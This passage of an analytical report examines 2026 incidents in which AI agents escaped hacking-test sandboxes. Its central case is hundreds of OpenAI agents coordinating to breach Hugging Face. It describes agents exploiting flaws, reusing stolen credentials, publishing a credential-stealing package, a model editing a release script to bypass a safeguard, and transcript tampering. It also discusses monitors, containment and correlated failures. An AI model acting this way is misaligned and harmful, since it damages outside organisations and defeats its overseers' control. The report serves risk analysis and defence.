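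TechCrunch's *How an OpenAI’s human mistake led to the AI-powered hack* (2026) had reported much the same view from cybersecurity experts the day after OpenAI took responsibility. *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version by Сизов (2026), includes a comment from Dan Guido, founder of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the incident, in translation, a containment failure with the safeguards switched off. The article adds that security professionals expect software to have flaws, so they see the real mistake as putting a package system at the edge of the sandbox.

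This argument is strong because a zero-day lets an attacker misuse a connection but can't create one where no path exists. Keirstead suggested having a person or system outside the sandbox put the packages that agents request in a read-only location. He also mentioned the data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. If the package server had held a fixed set of files and had no route to the internet, its flaws would have mattered much less.

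Some of OpenAI's other failures were basic. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine through a publicly known flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed on it. The same day, agents running on a different model regained administrator rights with keys left behind by the earlier attack. Egon Rinderer, an executive at the IT management company NinjaOne, told Cyber Daily that good malware had already done nearly everything these agents did. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that researchers took a similar view of the techniques used at Hugging Face, and describes the attack as loud and entirely stoppable.

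Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the incident, gave the best-known reply in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). She called it a "losing battle" to focus solely on securing test environments, which doesn't mean that better sandboxes are useless. She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will search hard for holes if they still have the same motives.

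OpenAI's experience supports her. Between 26 June and 13 July, its agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in the same package software, three of them after OpenAI had rebuilt the server and tightened its settings. Agents that can find new flaws within days will probably keep getting past a company that fixes them one at a time. Experts interviewed by Alspach in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* therefore think that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the most capable models, and that these tests may need an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside.

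*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026), an essay first published in Foreign Policy, takes a more extreme position. Its subheading is "Attempts at control are futile." In the next sentence, Schneier urges policymakers to turn to defence, so the subheading seems to be more about controlling AI in general than about sandboxes. It would be too strong as a claim about sandboxes. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach something outside. The models did exploit configuration mistakes, but they did not compromise any system beyond the sandbox. Anthropic was searching its own records, but the result suggests that escape is not inevitable.

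The two sides are partly talking about different environments. The practitioners seem mostly right about hacking tests that can run with almost no connection to the outside world. But some tests need internet access, as AISI's did, and many agents are only useful because they can reach websites, email or a company's databases. Tests and agents like these can't be air-gapped, so their safety depends more on permissions, monitoring and the model's own behaviour. Cotra's argument is stronger in these cases.

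Bad engineering also doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. In *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing organisation Palisade Research, said the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to escape and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". METR's reading of the transcripts later supported him. Either a better sandbox or a better-behaved model could have prevented the intrusion, so asking which was the real cause isn't very useful. The practitioners' objection doesn't undermine the third premise for 2026, because a badly built sandbox is a control that failed.

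### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym on 20 July and removed the package server from the research environment where the agents had run. By 25 July, it had halted all use and training of the research model that led the attack. OpenAI has since blocked high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly. Tasks that need web content can use a store of saved pages. OpenAI also runs untrusted code inside stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation.

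OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning from internal coding to training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event and to page someone at any hour for the most serious ones. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This may be the most important change, because it reverses the reasoning of 27 June, when the run continued because there was no clear reason to stop it. The pause still depends on people following the rule. OpenAI is working on a way to end a run automatically if nobody responds, but had not finished it when the report came out in August.

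Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models while it built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. By the end of August the tests had resumed, although some high-risk training environments were still paused.

Anthropic asked its outside testers to commit to new rules as well, most of which correspond to something that had gone wrong:

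| What went wrong | New rule for outside testers |
|---|---|
| Machines were online by mistake | No internet access by default, and a check before every evaluation |
| Nobody had tested whether a model could get out | The model tries to escape first, under close human supervision |
| Targets vanished, so the tasks became impossible | Confirm beforehand that the task has a solution |
| Prompts did not say what was off-limits | State the permitted targets and actions |
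| Prompts claimed there was no internet access | Give an instruction not to use the internet |
| Nobody stopped the runs | Monitor continuously and end any run that leaves its scope |

The rule about wording is sensible and easy to adopt. If a model is told "you do not have internet access" and then discovers that it does, it can see that its instructions are wrong and may conclude that the internet is fake. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the machine is misconfigured.

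These rules apply to organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without the usual hacking safeguards.

### Whether anyone outside has checked

No outside organisation appears to have published a test of either company's new controls. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings about the incident, and OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed its plans. Neither replaces a public, independent test. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, and METR neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor tried to confirm it.

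Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators broader access, but it covers the four incidents, not the new safeguards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and wants them to have access to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

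Forlini noted in August that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how clearly the prompt set the limits. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

Governments have some power to demand answers. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and keep the models secure. But these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the July incident. The rules may therefore not cover unreleased models running with their safeguards off, which is how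 most of the known intrusions happened.

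## How a limited failure could become a large incident

The 2026 incidents did little damage compared with the worst computer failures of the past decade. Two of those failures help explain the difference, though neither involved an AI agent. In June 2017, an attack called NotPetya spread a destructive program around the world, and in July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike mistakenly sent out a faulty update.

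### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update

The NotPetya attack began at a small Ukrainian software firm. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) reports that about 1 million businesses, 80% of those in the country, used the firm's tax program, M.E.Doc. Hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence broke in using an employee's stolen password and exploiting a server that nobody had updated for four years. They gained administrator rights, hid a back door in the program's updates and used it to deliver NotPetya to customers.

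From there, NotPetya spread by itself in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already released a patch that many owners had not installed. It also took passwords from an infected computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines on the network, including patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could have recovered the data by paying.

The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa. Its internal networks were poorly separated, so the infection reached offices and ports across the world within minutes. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network. The attack paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports, and Maersk then spent 10 days rebuilding 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. NotPetya had wiped every copy of the system that controls who can log in to what, except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline.

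Maersk estimated its costs at $250 million to $300 million, and the drug company Merck lost $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. Fortune (2018) reported that Britain and the United States officially blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too.

The CrowdStrike failure involved no attacker. The company's security software regularly receives new data about threats, and customers had less control over these updates than over new versions of the program itself. On 19 July 2024, a bug in CrowdStrike's checking system let through faulty data that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the data 78 minutes after releasing it.

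That was long enough to affect 8.5 million devices, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Fortune 500 firms to see $5.4 billion in CrowdStrike losses* (2024). Parametrix estimated worldwide losses of up to $15 billion, Semafor reported.

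Withdrawing the update did not fix machines that had already crashed, so Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online ten days later.

The update also spread much faster than a typical attack. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that exploited the same Windows flaw as NotPetya a month earlier, infected up to 10,000 computers an hour. CrowdStrike's update disabled machines about 650 times as fast, because it used a channel that customers trusted and deliberately left open.

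### Which conditions the 2026 incidents met

Both failures became large because they involved a component that many organisations shared, and because the harmful code spread or installed itself automatically. The code also had enough privileges to disable a whole machine, and recovery was slow. The 2026 incidents met some of these conditions, but none met all four:

| Incident | Widely shared component | Automatic spread or installation | High privileges | Slow recovery |
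|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about two months in full at Maersk |
| CrowdStrike update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to ten days for most machines |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes, but agents did not alter what users download | No | Yes, on some clusters | No outage reported |
| Malicious Python package | The registry was shared, but hardly anyone wanted the package | Only on security scanners | Enough to steal one company's credentials | No outage reported |
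| PocketOS deletion | Only among the company's customers | No | Yes | Two or three days |

High privileges were the easiest condition to meet. Agents repeatedly obtained administrator rights or already had permission to delete live data. Automatic spread was the hardest condition to meet. Without it, an intruder has to break into each new victim separately.

An agent's mistake would probably resemble the CrowdStrike failure more than NotPetya. Such a failure would require an agent with authority over releases at a company whose software updates automatically. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra edited a release script to bypass a safeguard. The same behaviour at a company like CrowdStrike could send a bad update to millions of machines without any hacking.

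No such case seems to have become public. A good defence is to send each update to a few machines first and stop if they crash. CrowdStrike promised to do this for its threat data only after the outage. It had trusted its automatic checks partly because earlier updates had caused no trouble, and a company could easily come to trust an agent for the same reason.

### The malicious package with different numbers

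The package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI, the public Python registry, is a useful example because people have measured similar attacks. The number of systems that lose credentials to such a package is roughly:

hours online × installs per hour × share of installs that expose useful credentials

In the real case, the package was online for up to an hour, 15 systems ran it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model could use.

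For a popular package, the best comparison is LiteLLM, which programmers use to connect their software to AI models. In March 2026, attackers published versions of it that stole credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* on LiteLLM (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours 32 minutes before the registry blocked those versions, or about 47,000 an hour. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites a separate count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 61,000 an hour. The two counts differ on how long the versions were available, but their hourly rates are fairly similar.

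For the longest plausible exposure, PyPI (2025) reports that the most complex malware cases took up to four days to resolve. The figures below combine these numbers. They are illustrative and not forecasts:

| Scenario | Hours online | Installs per hour | Share exposing credentials | Systems losing credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly what happened | 1 | 15 | 1 in 15 | 1 |
| Every system exposes credentials | 1 | 15 | All | 15 |
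| Removal takes four days | 96 | 15 | 1 in 15 | 96 |
| Popular package | 1 | 47,000 | 1 in 15 | About 3,100 |
| Popular package online as long as LiteLLM | 2.5 | 47,000 | 1 in 15 | About 7,800 |
| The same, with more exposed credentials | 2.5 | 47,000 | Half | About 59,000 |

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result, but some can realistically vary much more than others. Compared with the real case, the share can rise at most 15-fold, the time online about 96-fold, and the installation rate more than 3,000-fold, so the popularity of the package matters most.

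The table treats each download as a separate computer, which probably inflates the number of victims, because an automated system may install the same package hundreds of times a day. But a share of 1 in 15 is probably too low for ordinary users. The real package apparently reached only security vendors, most of which isolated it, and a programmer's laptop is more likely to hold passwords to important systems.

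To get its code into a popular package, an agent would need a maintainer's credentials or a maintainer willing to accept the code. Both are plausible. The LiteLLM attackers got in after an earlier compromise exposed an access token, and OpenAI's agents found valid Hugging Face credentials in public. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get a maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it.

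The formula also leaves out automatic spread. If stolen credentials include the right to publish other packages, an attacker can poison those too. If each poisoned package led to two more, the tenth round would add about 1,000 packages. With an average of 0.5 more per package, the outbreak would end after about two packages in total.

Attacks that grow by using one credential to find the next have already happened. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the Shai-hulud attack compromised more than 1,000 packages on npm, a registry for JavaScript software. It was part of a campaign that exposed an estimated 25,000 code repositories. No 2026 agent is known to have started anything similar by overstepping its task, but OpenAI's agents did use one credential to find the next at Hugging Face.

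### What administrator access could have permitted

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had enough access to do more harm than they did. They controlled machines in several clusters and could probably have shut down or damaged the services running there. That might have seriously disrupted a large organisation, which is the threshold for category 3 on the British scale. Hugging Face later rebuilt the affected servers, so any outage would probably have been temporary.

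Reaching the platform's users would have been harder. In the comparable attack on M.E.Doc, hackers stole a password, gained administrator rights, altered the software and got customers to install it. OpenAI's agents took steps similar to the first three, including changing a private code repository, but OpenAI found that the change never reached a release.

The agents were more than one step from causing another NotPetya. A person or an automated system would have had to approve the change, and users would have had to install it before anyone noticed. NotPetya also included tools for spreading from machine to machine, which a poisoned update does not have by default.

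Still, a poisoned release from a popular platform could spread widely without such tools. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version automatically. If users of Hugging Face's software had similar habits, a large share of them would have installed a bad release within hours. Users who had pinned their installs to a specific earlier version would have been safe.

An agent came closer to automatic installation inside OpenAI. It replaced a file on the package server, and OpenAI's systems would have run the replacement if they had then started or restarted a particular kind of test target. This would probably have let the agent cheat on a hacking test, with little effect outside OpenAI, but replacing a file on a server that supplied customers would have been much more serious.

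### Attackers who want a large incident

The other path to a large incident is deliberate misuse, which doesn't require a model to disobey anyone. A criminal or hostile government might use a model to target the most popular package or to spread as widely as possible, which an agent trying to pass a test has no reason to do.

Anthropic disclosed the best-known early case in November 2025. A group the company calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and that the agent automated 80 to 90% of the work, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

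The attackers manipulated a released product into doing this, so the case is evidence that production safeguards can fail against a determined user. Thirty is the number of targets, not successful break-ins. The automated share measures the amount of work, and the people supervising the agent may still have made most of the important decisions. The campaign also aimed to steal information, not to shut down a service.

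By late 2026, several governments and companies had described more automated attacks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent, which was fast but noisy and left investigators plenty of traces. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* adds that the hackers targeted France and quotes Google's description of a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed".

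Another tool, CyberStrikeAI, appeared in more than one campaign. Microsoft linked it to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruders accessed subscriber records and installed remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). A campaign against Japanese targets used 44 AI agents (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026).

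Switzerland has officially confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). A breach of an infrastructure operator doesn't necessarily disrupt its service, and five known attacks are a poor guide to the success rate, since failed attempts are easier to miss. India's government cyber response team has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

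None of these attacks appears to have caused disruption on the scale of NotPetya, but they suggest that attackers are handing more of the work to models. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally of reported cases, lists 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. The AI carried out attack work in 79 of the 2026 cases (45%), up from 16% in 2025.

These are counts of published reports, so some of the rise may reflect closer attention from investigators and journalists. Only 57 of the 289 cases since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers. The tally also includes 25 cases in which the AI ran the attack by itself, so Google's "first" must depend on a stricter definition.

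### Models without a developer in control

Anthropic was able to disrupt the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. A developer couldn't do the same with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it privately. Users can also modify the model to remove its refusals and any other controls the developer built into it.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold on 1 September 2026. If the lag stays constant, a comparable open-weight model would arrive around March or April 2027. This is a rough guess, because the gap could change and a benchmark may not capture everything that matters in a real attack.

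After METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Defense One (2026) reported a warning from Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, that a model as capable as the one behind the intrusion would become widely available if current trends continue. That model was an internal prototype, so it is harder to predict when open-weight models will match it.

Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before they release it. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

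Removing knowledge from a model is better than nothing, and a user can't get around it by persuading the model, as they might with a refusal. But a user with the weights could train the model on similar material again. Much of the model's cyber ability probably also comes from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model useless for its main purpose.

If closed models find most of the serious flaws first, the lag gives software makers some time to fix them before open-weight models become good enough to exploit them. But many machines may not get the fixes in time, as happened with NotPetya. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw for newer systems before hackers leaked the tool that exploited it, and the WannaCry attack then drew worldwide attention to the danger, but millions of machines still lacked the fix when NotPetya struck.

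### Whether defenders can keep the damage small

The general argument for optimism is that defenders own the systems. They can divide their networks, monitor them, install fixes and rebuild after an attack, while an intruder has to work with whatever it finds. Good evidence supports parts of this argument, but the argument is stronger for a well-run company than for all the companies that depend on the same software.

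Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. Steinberg and colleagues argue that it would have greatly reduced Maersk's losses from NotPetya. Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign of the network's security before the attack, but their managers never carried it out, partly because it didn't count towards the managers' pay. Segmentation is less effective against an intruder with stolen credentials. OpenAI's agents used such credentials to get round the network protections on Hugging Face's source code.

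Segmentation also does little to contain a bad update from a trusted supplier. CrowdStrike's customers installed its software on machines throughout their networks, and the faulty update went directly to those machines.

Registry defences have a good record with obscure packages. PyPI's own systems removed the Mythos 5 package within about an hour. In 2025, PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within 4 hours and 92% within 24. Security Boulevard reported that the number of malicious packages found on PyPI fell by 43% that year, although the total across all registries rose by 73%.

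The defences were slower in the more important case, the poisoned LiteLLM release. Nobody reported it for 1 hour 19 minutes, and the registry took another 1 hour 12 minutes to block it. This was partly because malware inside a trusted package is harder to spot than a suspicious new package. People also discovered the malware partly by luck. Trend Micro explains that they found it because a bug in the attackers' code crashed programmers' machines. A more careful attacker, or a more capable model, might have stayed hidden for longer.

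PyPI recommends that users protect themselves with a cooldown, a setting that stops a computer from installing any package until it has been public for, say, three days. Security vendors scan new packages anyway, so most malware would be gone by then. A three-day wait would have protected users from the LiteLLM release, which the registry blocked in under three hours.

But cooldowns conflict with the other main advice in 2026, which is to install security fixes within hours because models can exploit known flaws so quickly. PyPI acknowledges the conflict and notes that some update tools let security fixes skip the wait. That seems a sensible compromise, but it requires users to set up both the cooldown and the exemption properly, and many of the installs that fetched the poisoned LiteLLM release had no such protection.

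Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face used language models to detect and analyse the July intrusion, but the models helped most after the agents were already inside. A defender can avoid the refusals that delayed Hugging Face by preparing a suitable model in advance, though a small company is unlikely to have done so.

SANS Internet Storm Center argues that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster without changing how they work, so isolation and limited credentials still stop them. This is mostly right, but the supporting evidence is out of date. In July it cited the strongest models solving only about 10 to 20% of the tasks on demanding hacking tests, but by September GPT-6 Astra was solving 42% of ExploitGym. Speed and cost also greatly affect the size of an incident. A defence that stops 99% of attacks lets through ten times as many when attackers make ten times as many attempts.

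The case for scepticism is strongest for physical damage. Power stations and water plants use specialised equipment, and taking over an office computer doesn't automatically let an intruder operate a pump or open a circuit breaker. Human hackers have still managed to disrupt power supplies. According to a Wired article reprinted by the security company ISSP, the group behind NotPetya had earlier cut power in Ukraine in two successive winters, causing the first confirmed blackouts by hackers. Claude Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but in only 3 of 10 attempts and with no defenders present.

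A cyber incident can also disrupt physical operations when no one has tampered with industrial equipment. NotPetya left crane operators unable to load ships and interrupted Merck's production of medicines and vaccines. A faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted hospitals and airports. In both cases, the operations depended on ordinary computers that had stopped working. An agent that disabled enough ordinary computers could therefore interrupt essential services for days, even if it could not control industrial equipment.

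## How rare and how contained these failures are

So far, nobody has publicly linked a national-scale incident to an agent that overstepped its task. The published cases in which a model got into someone else's system are few compared with the number of times companies have run these models, and most did little harm. This record is the best reason to think the danger is small, although the low rates measure something narrower than they seem to. They are also reassuring only if agents fail one at a time, and more than one of OpenAI's agents failed at once.

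### Why some experts are not alarmed

In its first search, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. Nearly all the known intrusions by any developer's models happened in tests or training with the production safeguards off. The models were trying to get a flag, a score or some figures, and they seldom did damage that did not help them do so.

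People had relaxed the controls on OpenAI's model and underestimated how good it would be at finding an unexpected path, according to Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*. If there was a failure, Buckley said, "it isn't that the AI wanted to hack something". In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices". Khlaaf also suspects that talk of autonomous models suits OpenAI because it shifts the blame and makes the product look powerful.

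The computer scientist Cal Newport is the most dismissive, writing in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that "nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened." Newport argues that systems built for such a test are supposed to get around restrictions and break into servers, and that language models often produce odd plans. But Newport wrote this in July, before investigators revealed how many agents had been working together, and a single odd plan doesn't explain that many agents cooperating. Newport's practical point that a more careful company would have avoided the intrusion still holds.

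The argument is stronger when its parts are combined, because a serious incident requires an agent to get into an outside system, have some reason to do great damage there, and succeed before anyone stops it. If the first happens in 1 run in 23,500, Anthropic's early figure, and each of the others happens in 1 case in 100, a serious incident would happen in about 1 run in 235 million. Both 1-in-100 figures are guesses, and a sceptic could reasonably make them smaller.

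However, a billion runs at that rate would still produce about four serious incidents. A high failure rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying without getting tired. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* describes the techniques as familiar, as the sceptics do, and reports that most of the agents' recovered actions failed. The security company calls the operation "noisy and failure-prone", but says the agents needed only a few successful chains of actions to have a material impact.

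### What the rates measure

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a million similar runs would give about 43 break-ins. Similar runs are hacking tests without filters in which the model might have been able to reach the internet. Four of the six runs attacked the same company during the same exercise, so it may be fairer to count three incidents, or about 21 per million runs. With only three incidents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 62 per million, even if the incidents were independent.

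Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a later, much wider search that found four incidents, involving seven runs, in roughly 481 million transcripts. That is 1 run in 69 million, about 2,900 times lower than the first rate, but the models hadn't become any safer. The rate fell because the wider search included training environments, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a main agent starts. Most of these transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone.

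The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had internet access and a task it couldn't solve by permitted means. The best substitutes are tests that create those conditions on purpose:

| Setting | Runs with the behaviour | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wider search, all transcripts | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| The same search, transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
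| Anthropic's first search, hacking tests only | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra, internet apparently left on, earlier attempts failed | 60 | 499 | 1 in 8 |
| Anthropic's simulation for Claude Mythos 5, no solution within scope | 123 | 150 | 4 in 5 |

The rows don't count exactly the same behaviour, and the last two come from simulations designed to elicit it, but correcting for these differences could not plausibly close so large a gap. The overall rate is roughly the share of runs with dangerous conditions multiplied by how often the model oversteps in them. If the conditions arise in 1 run in 10,000 and the model oversteps in a third of those runs, the overall rate is 1 in 30,000, close to what Anthropic first found. A low overall rate can therefore mean that the model behaves well in dangerous conditions, or just that it seldom encounters them.

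A configuration mistake can change the conditions for thousands of runs at once, so a company that has measured a rate of 1 in 23,500 should not expect that rate to continue after someone leaves a network connection open.

High conditional rates also appear outside hacking tests. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but rarely did anything worse. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, reports that the latest models misused the credentials or files left within reach in 0.6 to 1.6% of tests, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

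Simple precautions also reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, according to O'Rahilly and Kaviani. In the best case, that would lower the rate from a third to little more than 1%. This is good evidence for the sceptics' view that ordinary care greatly reduces these failures, although it comes from the company that makes the models and designed the test scenarios.

OpenAI's record from ordinary coding looked even better. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. The system found no sabotage or scheming, and the most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting round restrictions, each affected less than 1% of traffic. But 1% of ten million runs is 100,000. The results were also a poor guide to how agents behave in the kind of test that led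 to the attack on Hugging Face, which the system did not cover.

### Why copies of a model fail together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on its hacking test in July. At Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500, between one and four of them would be expected to attack an outsider. According to METR, about 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 1% and 6% of the agents joined the board, depending on what "tens of thousands" means.

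One reason for the difference is that most of the attackers shared a model and a network, and many had impossible tasks, so whatever led one agent to look for a way out was likely to affect the others. The other reason is that they influenced each other through the board.

This makes an average rate misleading. If failures were independent, a million runs at Anthropic's rate would nearly always produce between 25 and 60 break-ins, mostly small ones against different victims. If the same number of failures came in groups of 700, there would be one group for about every 16 million runs, and a company could easily complete ten million runs without a failure. The company might well conclude that its models were safe, and soon afterwards 700 of them could attack the same target.

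A group of cooperating agents is more likely to cause a serious incident than scattered failures are, because the agents can share what they find and concentrate on one victim. A second safeguard also helps less when it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. Two monitors that each miss 1 attack in 100 would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but if both run on the same model, the same excuse may get past both, so they could miss more.

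Correlated failures give defenders one advantage, since a single fix can work on every copy once someone has noticed the problem. Removing the package server would have cut off the whole message board, and better training improves all the runs of a new model.

### Incidents missing from the count

Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents it now knows about. The company had used AI agents to search quickly, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August, about seven months after the missed incident, while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then ran the wider search, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

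That result is fairly reassuring, because a search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would have found all four again only about 6% of the time. However, Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and a search that finds familiar cases may still miss new kinds.

Victims cannot be relied on to catch failures that developers miss, since the first two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Outside researchers helped expose the German wiki incident, but their first account was incomplete. Nolan reported that they later found activity before and after the period it covered. Forlini adds that, of the four June incidents OpenAI published in October, the company did not learn of three until August or September.

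The records may also be unreliable. METR found small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Larger and more careful fakes would be harder to find, so not finding any is weak evidence that none existed.

Outsiders can't correct for much of this because disclosure is largely voluntary. In September, OpenAI admitted that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Voluntary disclosure also penalises openness, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results looks worse than one that never searches.

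### Incidents counted too generously

Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. This is the largest number in circulation, and it includes failed attempts and some tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused any real-world harm. Calling them all "security incidents" puts a blocked attempt to leave a sandbox in the same category as the break-in at Hugging Face.

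Such totals also depend on how much testing a company does. A company that doubled its testing would find roughly twice as many cases even if the risk stayed the same. Axios points out that even a small percentage of hundreds of thousands of test runs can be a large number. It cites Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but only in adversarial tests where the task had no other solution.

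Incident records built from press coverage can also be wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that builds incident entries from news articles and uses AI to label them. Its entry on the July intrusion, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, identifies the system as ChatGPT and lists human or fundamental rights among the harms. The investigations support neither label. The entry does group the articles under one event, but a cruder tally might count each article separately. Nolan dates the Hugging Face attack to August instead of July, and an automated tally could easily count that as a second attack.

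Even careful people can count the same events differently. The July intrusion is one incident if you count events, five if you count the platforms mentioned in the OECD entry, and about 700 if you count agents. Companies that sell security products have a reason to prefer the larger numbers, and some of them publish their own tallies.

Disclosure dates can also create a false trend. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a trickle of incidents becoming a flood in September. But most of the cases on OpenAI's disclosure page happened in May or June, and OpenAI agents made more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site between April and June. The September increase was largely in disclosures, so it doesn't show that agents had begun to behave worse.

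The undercount is probably larger for quiet break-ins, which victims don't notice and companies can keep to themselves, while the overcount is probably larger for misbehaviour in general, since a loose definition can include almost anything. Neither bias is likely to have hidden a national-scale outage, because people would notice one. They might not learn for some time that an agent was responsible, as happened at Hugging Face.

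### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

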